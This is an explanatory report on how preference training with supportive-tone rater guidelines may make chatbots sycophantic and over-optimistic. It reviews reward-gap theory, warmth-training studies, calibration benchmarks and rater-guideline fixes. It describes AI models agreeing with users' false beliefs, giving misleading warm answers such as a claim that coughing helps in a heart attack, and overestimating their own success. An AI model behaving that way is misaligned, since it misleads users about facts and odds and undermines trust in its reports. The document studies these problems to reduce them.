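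Shared working conditions also make such a bias harder to detect. When raters in the same group tend to err together, each additional rater provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater judged one pair, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, too large to reliably detect a three-point bias. The bias would still enter the reward, because correlation between raters makes the average less precise without changing its expected value.

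### From a reward gap to the chatbot's replies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when a policy trains on a biased reward. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief and doesn't measure inflated odds. However, its main theorem holds for any property that can be scored within fixed limits, so it should also apply to over-optimistic content, though this is an extrapolation from the paper.

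The theorem begins with the standard training objective of average reward minus a KL penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The optimisation strength β is 1/τ, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. The new average of any property is therefore its old average with each reply weighted by e^(βr). Subtracting the old average gives

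change in the property = Cov(property, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Both quantities on the right are calculated over the replies the policy would have written before training. A property becomes more common if replies with it tend to get higher weights.

For a property that a reply either has or lacks, the result can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies with the property, and m₀ is the average over replies without it. Suppose that 20% of the chatbot's replies about manuscripts are over-optimistic before training, that these replies all score 0.6 higher than the accurate ones, and that the optimisation strength is 2. The odds before training are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The ratio m₁/m₀ is e^(2 × 0.6), or about 3.3, so the new odds are 0.83 and the share of over-optimistic replies rises to about 45%. With the smaller weight of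 0.45 that the Bradley-Terry formula might produce, the share would rise to about 38%.

The table shows how the result depends on the reward gap and the strength of optimisation. The three-point shift in raters' preferences would produce a gap of 0.12.

| Optimisation strength β | Share after training, gap of 0.12 | Share after training, gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 31% |
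| 2 | 24% | 45% |
| 5 | 31% | 83% |
| 10 | 45% | 99% |

A preference that would be hard to notice among raters can more than double the share of over-optimistic replies if optimisation is strong. These results assume an ideal policy trained on a fixed reward. A real training run may stop well before the share rises that far, and Shapira and colleagues note that approximations in the reward model and the training algorithm could change the effect.

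When optimisation is weak, the share of over-optimistic replies changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × the mean reward gap, where p is the original share. In the example this gives 2 × 0.16 × 0.6, or 19 percentage points, against 25 from the exact formula. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training adds little over-optimism when the chatbot almost never gives inflated odds. If only 1% of replies were over-optimistic initially, the share would rise to about 3% with β = 2. Training should therefore have little effect on answers to questions that state the base rate, since the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested simply repeated it.

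The theorem also implies that training can increase optimism even when the reward model measures tone perfectly and gives no credit for optimism at equal tone. If the chatbot's warm replies tend to be optimistic, its optimistic replies will earn more on average because they are warmer. With the same average gap of 0.6 and a similar spread of tone in both groups, training would again raise the share of optimistic replies from 20% to about 45%. Testing the reward model on matched pairs would not detect the problem, because the link between warmth and optimism comes from the chatbot's replies. One remedy would be to teach the chatbot to write warm, accurate replies before preference training, but that would not be enough if the reward model also rewarded optimism itself.

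*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives a practical example of both effects. It describes training a chatbot on a reward that predicts whether users will react to a reply with "Love". The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length changed by no more than 2%. The developers had made sure beforehand that the reward was only weakly correlated with length. The result is evidence that training strengthens the tone a reward favours, but it gives little information about accuracy.

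Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N replies and returning the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula:

change in the property = N × Cov(property, U^(N − 1))

U is the share of replies whose reward is no higher than the given reply's. When N is large, raising U to the power N − 1 gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring replies. If every over-optimistic reply outscored every accurate one, choosing the best of four would raise the over-optimistic share from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The share would stay at 20% if reward were unrelated to optimism, and a modest reward gap would put it somewhere in between.

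### Which preferences create a gap

To trace a reward gap back to the labels, Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one reply has the property and the other lacks it. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability p that raters choose the reply with the property into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). They call the average of these log-odds the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, the statistic equals the mean reward gap.

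One kind of reply can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few lopsided results can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that in 90% of mixed pairs the over-optimistic reply is mildly inflated and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the other 10% it is wildly inflated and they choose it 1% of the time. Raters then choose the over-optimistic reply 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.6), or about −0.09, so over-optimistic replies have a lower average reward.

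Very weak optimisation would reduce over-optimism, as a developer who looked only at that average would expect. At a strength of 2, however, the share of over-optimistic replies would rise from 20% to 34%, because training would nearly eliminate the wild claims while favouring the mild ones. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal, which occurs because strong optimisation depends mainly on the highest-scoring replies in each group. The writer would get a chatbot that almost never promises success but often presents a 10% chance as 25%. This may be the most likely form of the problem, since a rater with no time to check a figure can still recognise an absurd one.

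Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, and the bias statistic can then differ in sign from the reward model's gap. The researchers construct an example with four replies in which the statistic is positive (0.32) but the best-fitting reward model has a slightly negative gap (−0.07). They also prove that the statistic has the same sign as the gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

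They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer the reply that feels more supportive of the user, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief. Because of the second possibility, they conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters. The same could be true of optimism, since a writer judging replies about their own manuscript has an obvious reason to prefer the higher number. They tested neither idea on raters.

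### Reward gaps in existing models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps in favour of agreement occur in practice. They used factual questions to which a user had added a doubt or a wrong suggestion, such as a tentative guess that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three openly available reward models, trained on human preferences and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

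The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The proportions were similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Agreement won slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. Any bias towards optimism might be just as uneven across prompts.

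The gaps predicted how selecting replies by reward would affect sycophancy. As N increased, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic replies more often on prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the other prompts. A version of Llama 3 was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This comparison is weaker evidence for the theorem because the researchers did not vary the reward while keeping everything else the same.

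The experiment also mixes tone with content. An instruction to support the user is likely to produce a more encouraging reply than an instruction to correct mistakes. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect a preference for this encouraging style, and they didn't control for length or the strength of positive sentiment. A reward for warmth alone could therefore explain why agreement won on some prompts. To separate the effects of tone and content, they would have needed warm corrections and plainly worded agreement.

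A study of single words comes closer to measuring how a reward model responds to positive language. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit, and each vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

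The reward models gave higher scores to words with positive associations, as measured by two standard word lists. Eight of the ten also distinguished more sharply between degrees of positive sentiment than between degrees of negative sentiment. One model gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun properly answers the question. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, so reward models built for the same purpose can differ considerably in what they reward.

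The question limits what the result can show about optimism, because a positive word is a better answer when someone asks for the greatest thing ever. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and five of the ten reward models were more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones. The reward models were responding to the question, as they should, and none of the answers stated a probability.

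Christian and colleagues point out that companies ask raters which reply is better, not which is worse, and suggest that this framing may make reward models more sensitive to positive qualities than to negative ones. If so, a small difference in encouragement might affect a reward model's score more than a small error in the stated odds. But their study tested one-word answers, so it can't establish this for full replies.

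Some of the scores also had little to do with human preferences about content. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to common words, and models built from the same underlying language model tended to rank words similarly, even after the researchers accounted for their performance on a standard benchmark. A reward model may therefore inherit some of its leanings from the text its underlying model was first trained on. If a reward model favoured a 50% estimate, a company would need to compare reward models trained on labels from different guidelines before blaming its raters or their guideline.

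### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

If a reward gap makes a property more common, a developer can subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every reply that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with a false belief more common:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no greater than m₀, no penalty is needed. Of the policies that meet this condition, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what the chatbot would otherwise have learned.

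In the first manuscript example, the penalty is ½ × ln(3.3), or 0.6, which exactly removes the reward gap and keeps the share of over-optimistic replies at 20%. In the example with mild and wild claims, the penalty is about 0.35, even though over-optimistic replies already had a lower average reward. A developer who set the penalty from the average gap would have concluded that none was needed.

Shapira and colleagues describe a separate penalty for each prompt and a simpler version that uses one penalty for all relevant prompts. They did not test either in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still untested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

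Even a perfect penalty would only stop over-optimism from growing. If 20% of replies were over-optimistic before preference training, 20% would still be afterwards. That could be a serious limitation, because the small models Yang and colleagues examined already had most of their sycophancy before preference training.

The penalty also requires a reliable detector of the property, because an imperfect one may lead the policy to inflate claims in ways that escape the penalty. Agreement is hard to detect because a chatbot can endorse a belief indirectly through what it mentions. Over-optimism is harder to detect, since a detector without data on how often agents accept manuscripts can't identify 50% as too high. It might penalise encouraging language instead, which would make the chatbot colder without correcting its numbers.

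## What happens to facts and probabilities in trained models

If a model's warm replies tend to contain more errors, training that favours warmth will also favour errors, even if raters never reward the errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that a model that learns to sound warmer becomes less accurate.

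The models in the experiment learned warmth by imitating rewritten replies, with no rater preferences or reward model involved, so the result shows warmth and accuracy interacting without the first three links of the chain. The researchers also tested only facts. The evidence on whether chatbots inflate probabilities is weaker.

### Training on warm replies

For training data, Ibrahim's team selected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, which contained 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, and told it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. They then checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

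They then fine-tuned five finished chatbots (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o), training each one further to imitate the rewrites. People judged the new versions' replies to be warmer, and a program found that the replies sounded more like a friend than a stranger.

Warm training made wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more likely on average, after adjustment for differences between models and tests. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge (TriviaQA). The original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was 60.3%.

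The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for the public, gives two examples. Most models say that coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model might invite the user to explore an intriguing piece of history. Both answers are misleading, but only the one about coughing is over-optimistic, and it is also dangerous. The error rates combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the damage was over-optimism.

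The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question that expressed a feeling, described the user's relationship with the chatbot, said how much the answer mattered, or stated a wrong answer the user believed.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |
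| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figure for false beliefs compares warm models with original ones when both have been told the wrong answer. In the same analysis, warm models already had an error rate 6.8 points higher when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so the false belief widened the gap by only about four points.

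Sadness had the largest effect of any single feeling or circumstance, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. If the same holds for advice, a warm chatbot is more likely to give a wrong answer to a writer who mentions feeling low after a string of rejections than to other writers. However, the researchers added the statements of sadness to unrelated quiz and exam questions, where a sad user wouldn't want to hear any particular answer.

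The article's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points, but the article doesn't show how that range was calculated. It can't be the average, since the largest overall increase on any of the four tests is 8.6 points. The range probably describes particular models in the conditions that hurt them most, because the models differed widely. In a chart of results across all the tests, GPT-4o's losses appear to stay at about six points or less, while Qwen-32b's exceed 20 in the worst conditions. For an ordinary question, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

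An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap, because it compared 11.9 points with 6.8. The *Nature* version compares 11.9 with 7.43 and reports a 60% increase.

### Whether warmth was the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and on school mathematics (GSM8K), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

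The most important control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. So training on these conversations doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

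The researchers also instructed the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. It fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. This resembles giving raters a tone instruction, except that the instruction went to the chatbot.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment lacked a neutral control, because cold rewriting also changes the style and a direct style might itself improve accuracy. They therefore trained three small models on shared ChatGPT conversations with their original replies, and trained separate copies of the models on warm rewrites of those replies. Accuracy on three of the tests Ibrahim's team used, averaged over the three models, changed as follows.

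| Test | Trained on unaltered replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warm rewriting made almost no difference on average. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests. In a second experiment, they paired warm replies with 4,803 training questions from sources that resembled the tests. Accuracy on these three tests then fell by at most three points in any model.

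This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. All three of Shi's models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they trained on 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim's. The damage from so much retraining could hide a smaller effect of warmth. Llama-8b, the only model in both sets of training experiments, is also the one that lost general knowledge in Ibrahim's test, and Ibrahim's team didn't train a cold version of it. Cold versions of the larger models show that training on the same conversations can leave accuracy intact. Neither team trained those larger models on the unaltered replies, which would show how much of the gap between warm and cold versions comes from warmth reducing accuracy and how much from coldness improving it.

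Shi's other results are mixed. When GPT-4o-mini received the warm instruction from the *Nature* study, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, which supports Ibrahim's finding. The same instruction raised Llama-8b's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning. Shi and colleagues also put emotional remarks before or after factual questions. On TriviaQA, these remarks lowered the score of a warm version of Llama-8b by five points and that of the original model by four, so there was little sign of the widening gap that Ibrahim's team had found. But this result averages over four emotions, only one of which was sadness.

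A small experiment in the same paper more closely resembles how raters' judgments shape a chatbot. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one model with a reward for empathy and additional terms for length and response quality. The model became more empathetic, but it got worse at recalling facts and less honest about its own beliefs. The researchers call this result preliminary because it comes from a single training run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward also didn't come from raters following a guideline. Still, the result is direct evidence that a reward centred on manner can reduce accuracy.

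### What the warmth studies imply for the chain

Teaching the chatbot to write warm, accurate replies before preference training might counter a link between warmth and optimism. Ibrahim's rewrites were meant to be both warm and accurate, but models trained on them still became less accurate. The rewrites may have included too few warm replies that corrected the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding more, perhaps based on the responses of skilled therapists, but they didn't test this.

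The researchers offer two explanations for why warmth and error go together. Models first learn from human text, where people who are being warm often soften the truth. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. Both explanations remain possible because the researchers started with finished chatbots, which had already learned from human text and whatever later training their developers gave them. A company that finds its warm chatbot making more mistakes therefore can't conclude that its rater guideline is responsible.

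The models are also old or small. The strongest one in either study is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Neither study can show whether more capable models are better at separating a kind manner from false claims or have learned to associate the two more thoroughly.

### What OptimismBench measures

Neither team asked a warm model to estimate probabilities. OptimismBench, which Cho and Koshiyama released in July 2026, collects models' probability estimates for 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop adding online sales. Its measure, skew, combines a model's separate estimates of success and failure. Cho and Koshiyama call positive skew optimistic and negative skew pessimistic. The 14 models with positive skew ranged from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The two with negative skew were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet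 4.6 (−7.7).

The formula doesn't justify those names. Removing the brackets gives

skew = success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100

Skew measures only how far the sum of the two answers is above or below 100%, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. A model that answers 50% for acceptance and 80% for rejection has a skew of +30, and so does one that answers 80% for acceptance and 50% for rejection, although the second forecast is much more encouraging for the writer.

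Cho and Koshiyama illustrate the problem with their opening example, a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. Most people would call that model hopeful, but its skew is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimistic.

Skew needs no data on outcomes, which makes it convenient but also causes its flaw. Suppose the true chance of success is p percent. The error in the success estimate is success − p, and the error in the failure estimate is failure − (100 − p). The skew is the sum of these errors, success + failure − 100, which doesn't depend on p. But an optimistic model overstates success and understates failure, so its errors have opposite signs and cancel too. A model that answers 50% to both questions therefore has a skew of zero whatever the true chance is.

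Optimism depends on the difference between the errors:

optimism = (success error − failure error) / 2 = (success − failure + 100) / 2 − p

If the true acceptance rate is 10%, the model that answered 50% and 80% is too optimistic by 25 points, and the one that answered 80% and 50% is too optimistic by 55. This calculation requires the true rate, which OptimismBench doesn't have because its situations are invented.

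The separate averages for success and failure add some information. Cho and Koshiyama give them for six models, from a pilot with fewer runs.

| Model | Average success estimate | Average failure estimate | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −5.5 |
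| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −7.5 |

Only two of the six models rated success as more likely than failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark labels optimistic, leaned further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it labels pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama partly recognise the problem, describing GPT-5.4-mini's score as "joint inflation, not directional optimism", but they still count the model among the 14 optimistic ones.

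Even these averages can't show whether a model is too hopeful. If such situations turned out well 30% of the time, all six models would be too optimistic by about 16 to 21 points, but if they did so 60% of the time, all six would be too pessimistic.

A positive skew may instead reflect a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour answering yes and others no. A similar difference could explain why the sign of the skew varies between models. However, that test used yes-or-no questions about logic, so this explanation is only plausible.

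OptimismBench also includes what could have been a good test of preference training. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which had learned only from text, with the chat versions made from them. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 points in the one Mistral pair.

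These large changes show that later training affects how a model's probabilities add up, but not that it made Llama more hopeful or Qwen less so. The smallest Llama base model had a skew of −33.7, so its estimates of success and failure added up to only about 66% on average, perhaps just because it was bad at the task. Three of the base models gave a usable answer less than two-thirds of the time. Turning a base model into a chatbot also involves example replies as well as preference labels, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of raters even if skew measured optimism.

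### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Testing for optimism requires questions whose answers are now known. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 such yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, with mean signed errors of +11.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, +7.1 for Claude Sonnet and +14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

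Some of the models' training text may have included the outcomes, since the models made their forecasts years after many of the questions closed. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked. Leaked answers would shrink the errors, so the true lean is probably larger than the measured one.

These errors would show optimism only if "yes" were good news, and in questions about war it isn't. Averaged over the three models, the errors were largest for technology questions (+24.9 points) and smallest for geopolitics (+7.4). This would be consistent with some optimism if the technology questions were mostly about advances and the geopolitical ones mostly about conflict. But Spiro didn't sort questions by whether people would welcome the event, and only 24 questions were about technology.

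Models from three companies tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.77, so one company's guideline couldn't explain the errors they share. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters on Metaculus had a similar pattern of errors across topics, including an error of +25.0 points on technology. Spiro suggests that the models learned the pattern from human writing, but he also mentions similar preference training at all three companies as a possible cause.

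Other tests use events that are clearly good or bad. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. Compared with what learners actually did, its estimates were too high by 32.5 points on average, and by 46.8 points when it had more context about the learner. This over-optimism about another person is much larger than the errors on Metaculus.

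*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous complication after a brain haemorrhage. The model tended to overestimate the risk in the later phases and rated patients as low-risk much less often than the specialists did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply favoured good news.

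The models overestimated both the learners' chance of success and the patients' chance of a complication, and in both cases the event was the one named in the question. A tendency to favour yes would explain both results, as well as the errors on Metaculus and most of the positive scores on OptimismBench. Two specialised tests are too few to establish this, and the researchers used different models and questions, but it is a simpler explanation than optimism in one field and pessimism in another. A fair test of optimism should therefore use questions about acceptance in half the cases and about rejection in the other half, and check both sets of answers against outcomes.

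Business forecasts don't consistently err in one direction either. In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) asked Gemini models whether startups that had launched a product on Product Hunt would raise a large funding round within 18 months. Fewer than 1% of launches led to one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates were about 1.7 times the true rate, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash's were about 0.6 times. The models saw only anonymous figures, such as vote counts, and a hint about the base rate, so a founder's enthusiastic description could not have affected their estimates.

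The studies of mental health prognosis reviewed in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026) are weaker evidence because they compared models' predictions with experts' predictions rather than with patients' outcomes. GPT-3.5 was more pessimistic than the experts, while GPT-4, Bard and Claude were close to them. Many other tests do not report the direction of the error, including *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which reports average calibration errors of 12 to 39.5 points on 300 prediction market questions.

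### Models' forecasts of their own success

Models err most consistently when estimating their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three coding agents that completed between 22% and 35% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their chances. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gave models a record of their own attempts, half of which had failed, and every model still put its average chance of success above 50%.

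The problem also appears in more recent models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) describes a test in which a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because a solved conjecture had a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than an unsolved one. Apparently none of the 87 estimates was below 50%, so the sample may leave out problems on which the model was properly doubtful, and the gap between its estimates and its success rate could be smaller across all problems.

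These forecasts are over-optimistic in that outcomes were worse than the model predicted. They are also consistent with overconfidence and a bias towards answering yes, since success is the good outcome, the one that reflects well on the model, and the one the question names. They aren't evidence about a tone instruction, because no one needs consoling when a coding agent estimates its chance of fixing a bug.

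Models can do much better when they have relevant figures. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models that were given the success rates of other AI agents estimated how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 points. This agrees with the finding that models repeat a base rate when the question states it. A writer's question about a manuscript usually doesn't include such figures.

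### When the user hopes for good news

A rater who rewards support would presumably want the chatbot to be most encouraging to someone who badly wants a favorable answer. Testing this would require keeping the question the same and changing only the user's stated hope, which none of these studies does. *BASIL* varies who holds a belief about the answer, but belief is different from hope, since a writer can hope for acceptance while expecting rejection. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the user's feelings, but on questions where the user had no stake in a particular answer.

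The closest test is by Cho and Koshiyama, who changed "a person" in each situation to "you" or to a close friend of the user. This altered the skew by less than two points in the two models they tested, and they conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain their results. But skew can't detect the kind of sycophancy that matters here. If a model raised its estimate of success from 40% to 60% for a user's friend and lowered its estimate of failure from 60% to 40%, its skew would be zero before and after.

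Another of their experiments suggests that a hopeful user might easily move an estimate. Adding one favourable sentence to a situation, such as that a startup's founder had ten years of industry experience, raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, while adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The added facts were relevant, so the estimates should have moved somewhat. But a writer who wants good news will tend to mention the praise from friends and leave out the earlier rejections, which may raise the chatbot's estimate even if the chatbot is not biased toward pleasing the user.

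Prediction markets on whether someone will reach a personal goal could supply questions for a better test, because the good outcome is clear, someone is known to want it, and the result is on record. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that traders in these markets overestimate how often people succeed. This error matters too, because models learn from what people write. Clinical trials could also supply questions. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes asking models to predict the results of 200 to 500 completed trials. It expects the models to be too optimistic because journals prefer to publish successes, a bias that would come from the training text and not from raters.

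Ibrahim's pairs of warm and original models would suit either set of questions, because each pair differs only in the added training on warm replies. If the warm models gave higher odds of success and lower odds of failure than the originals, and the outcomes didn't justify the difference, the warmth training would have skewed their probability estimates. So far the researchers have asked those models about trivia, medicine and conspiracy theories, where an answer is either right or wrong.

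## Separating tone from accuracy when replies are rated

A company can improve its rater guideline without first proving that the old one inflated probabilities. It can define support more carefully, rank accuracy above tone, and have raters judge the two separately. Each change has drawbacks. Only an experiment on raters would show how much harm the original tone instruction did.

### Rewriting the guideline

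When a guideline asks for supportive replies without defining support, raters use their own definitions, and some will assume that support includes good news. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the instructions when raters understand a term differently, instead of treating their disagreement as a difference in values. A definition can list what a supportive reply may do, such as recognise the user's effort, break bad news considerately or suggest a next step. It should also say that being supportive must not change the probabilities, the factual claims or the assessment of the user's work. Raters should still be allowed to reward hopeful facts, such as the better odds of approaching several agents, or they may start marking down good news that is true. The main drawback is a longer guideline, which hurried raters may not finish reading.

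Besides a definition, the guideline needs an order of priority for cases where the warmer reply is less accurate. Under an accuracy-first rule, tone decides only between replies that are equally accurate. The rule needs a tolerance, because otherwise a cold reply that gives the chance of acceptance as 10% would beat a kind one that gives it as 11%. If the evidence supports a chance between 5% and 15%, the guideline can count any figure in that range as accurate. This is easier to apply than OpenAI's exception for outputs that are only slightly less truthful. However, raters have to know what the evidence is, and the company gets less information about tone because raters no longer record which reply sounds better when one of them is wrong.

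Because people copy the examples in their instructions, a guideline should include a warm reply that gives bad news. But if the reply with the lower figure wins in every example, raters may learn to reward pessimism, so at least one example should show accurate good news rated above a needlessly gloomy reply. Someone also has to research the figures used in the examples.

Suppose the guideline for a writing assistant originally contains this passage:

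> Good replies are encouraging and supportive. Prefer the reply that would make the user feel better about their goal. Replies should also be accurate.

The second sentence does the most damage, because it makes the user's feelings the test and a writer will feel better about 50% than about 10%. The third sentence mentions accuracy but gives it no rank. A revised passage might read:

Rater instructions can separate tone from accuracy by having raters judge accuracy first. Raters compare the facts and probabilities in each reply with a source on their screen and prefer the reply that agrees with it, or the closer one if neither does. If the replies are equally accurate, raters prefer the more supportive one. A supportive reply recognises the user's effort or feelings, gives bad news considerately and offers a useful next step. Raising the odds, praising work without a reason and leaving out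 bad news that the user asked about do not count as support. For example, if the source says that agents accept 5% to 15% of similar manuscripts, the best reply is "Finishing a book takes real persistence, and I hope it finds a home. The chance of acceptance is about 10%." A reply that gives only the 10% figure comes second, and both beat a reply that says 50%, however kind it is. Similarly, if the source says that about 80% of students at this stage pass the course, a reply that says 80% beats one that says 50%, even if the second sounds more cautious.

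### Asking separate questions

A rating form can ask which reply agrees better with the source and, separately, which has the more supportive tone, because an overall choice doesn't show the rater's reason. Each question can allow a tie. If a rater picks the 10% reply for accuracy and the 50% reply for tone, the company can see that the two judgments conflict.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind took this approach further in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up answers on the web, and asked raters about individual rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Raters also judged the same conversations against one general rule about harm. Agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it broke the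 general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Specific questions also affected what people noticed. When participants tried to provoke Sparrow into harmful replies, those given the general rule seemed less likely to think of financial advice, although their instructions listed it as an example. A rater asked only to pick the better reply may likewise forget to consider the odds, even if the guideline mentions accuracy. But at least 19 of 566 conversations that tested the general rule exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a form with separate questions should keep a general one, or at least a space for comments.

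Specific questions seem to help with facts too. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave workers source passages and had them mark false or unverifiable statements, irrelevant passages and missing information in answers to factual questions. The workers agreed more on each of these than on which answer was better overall, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. Higher agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, since they can share a mistake.

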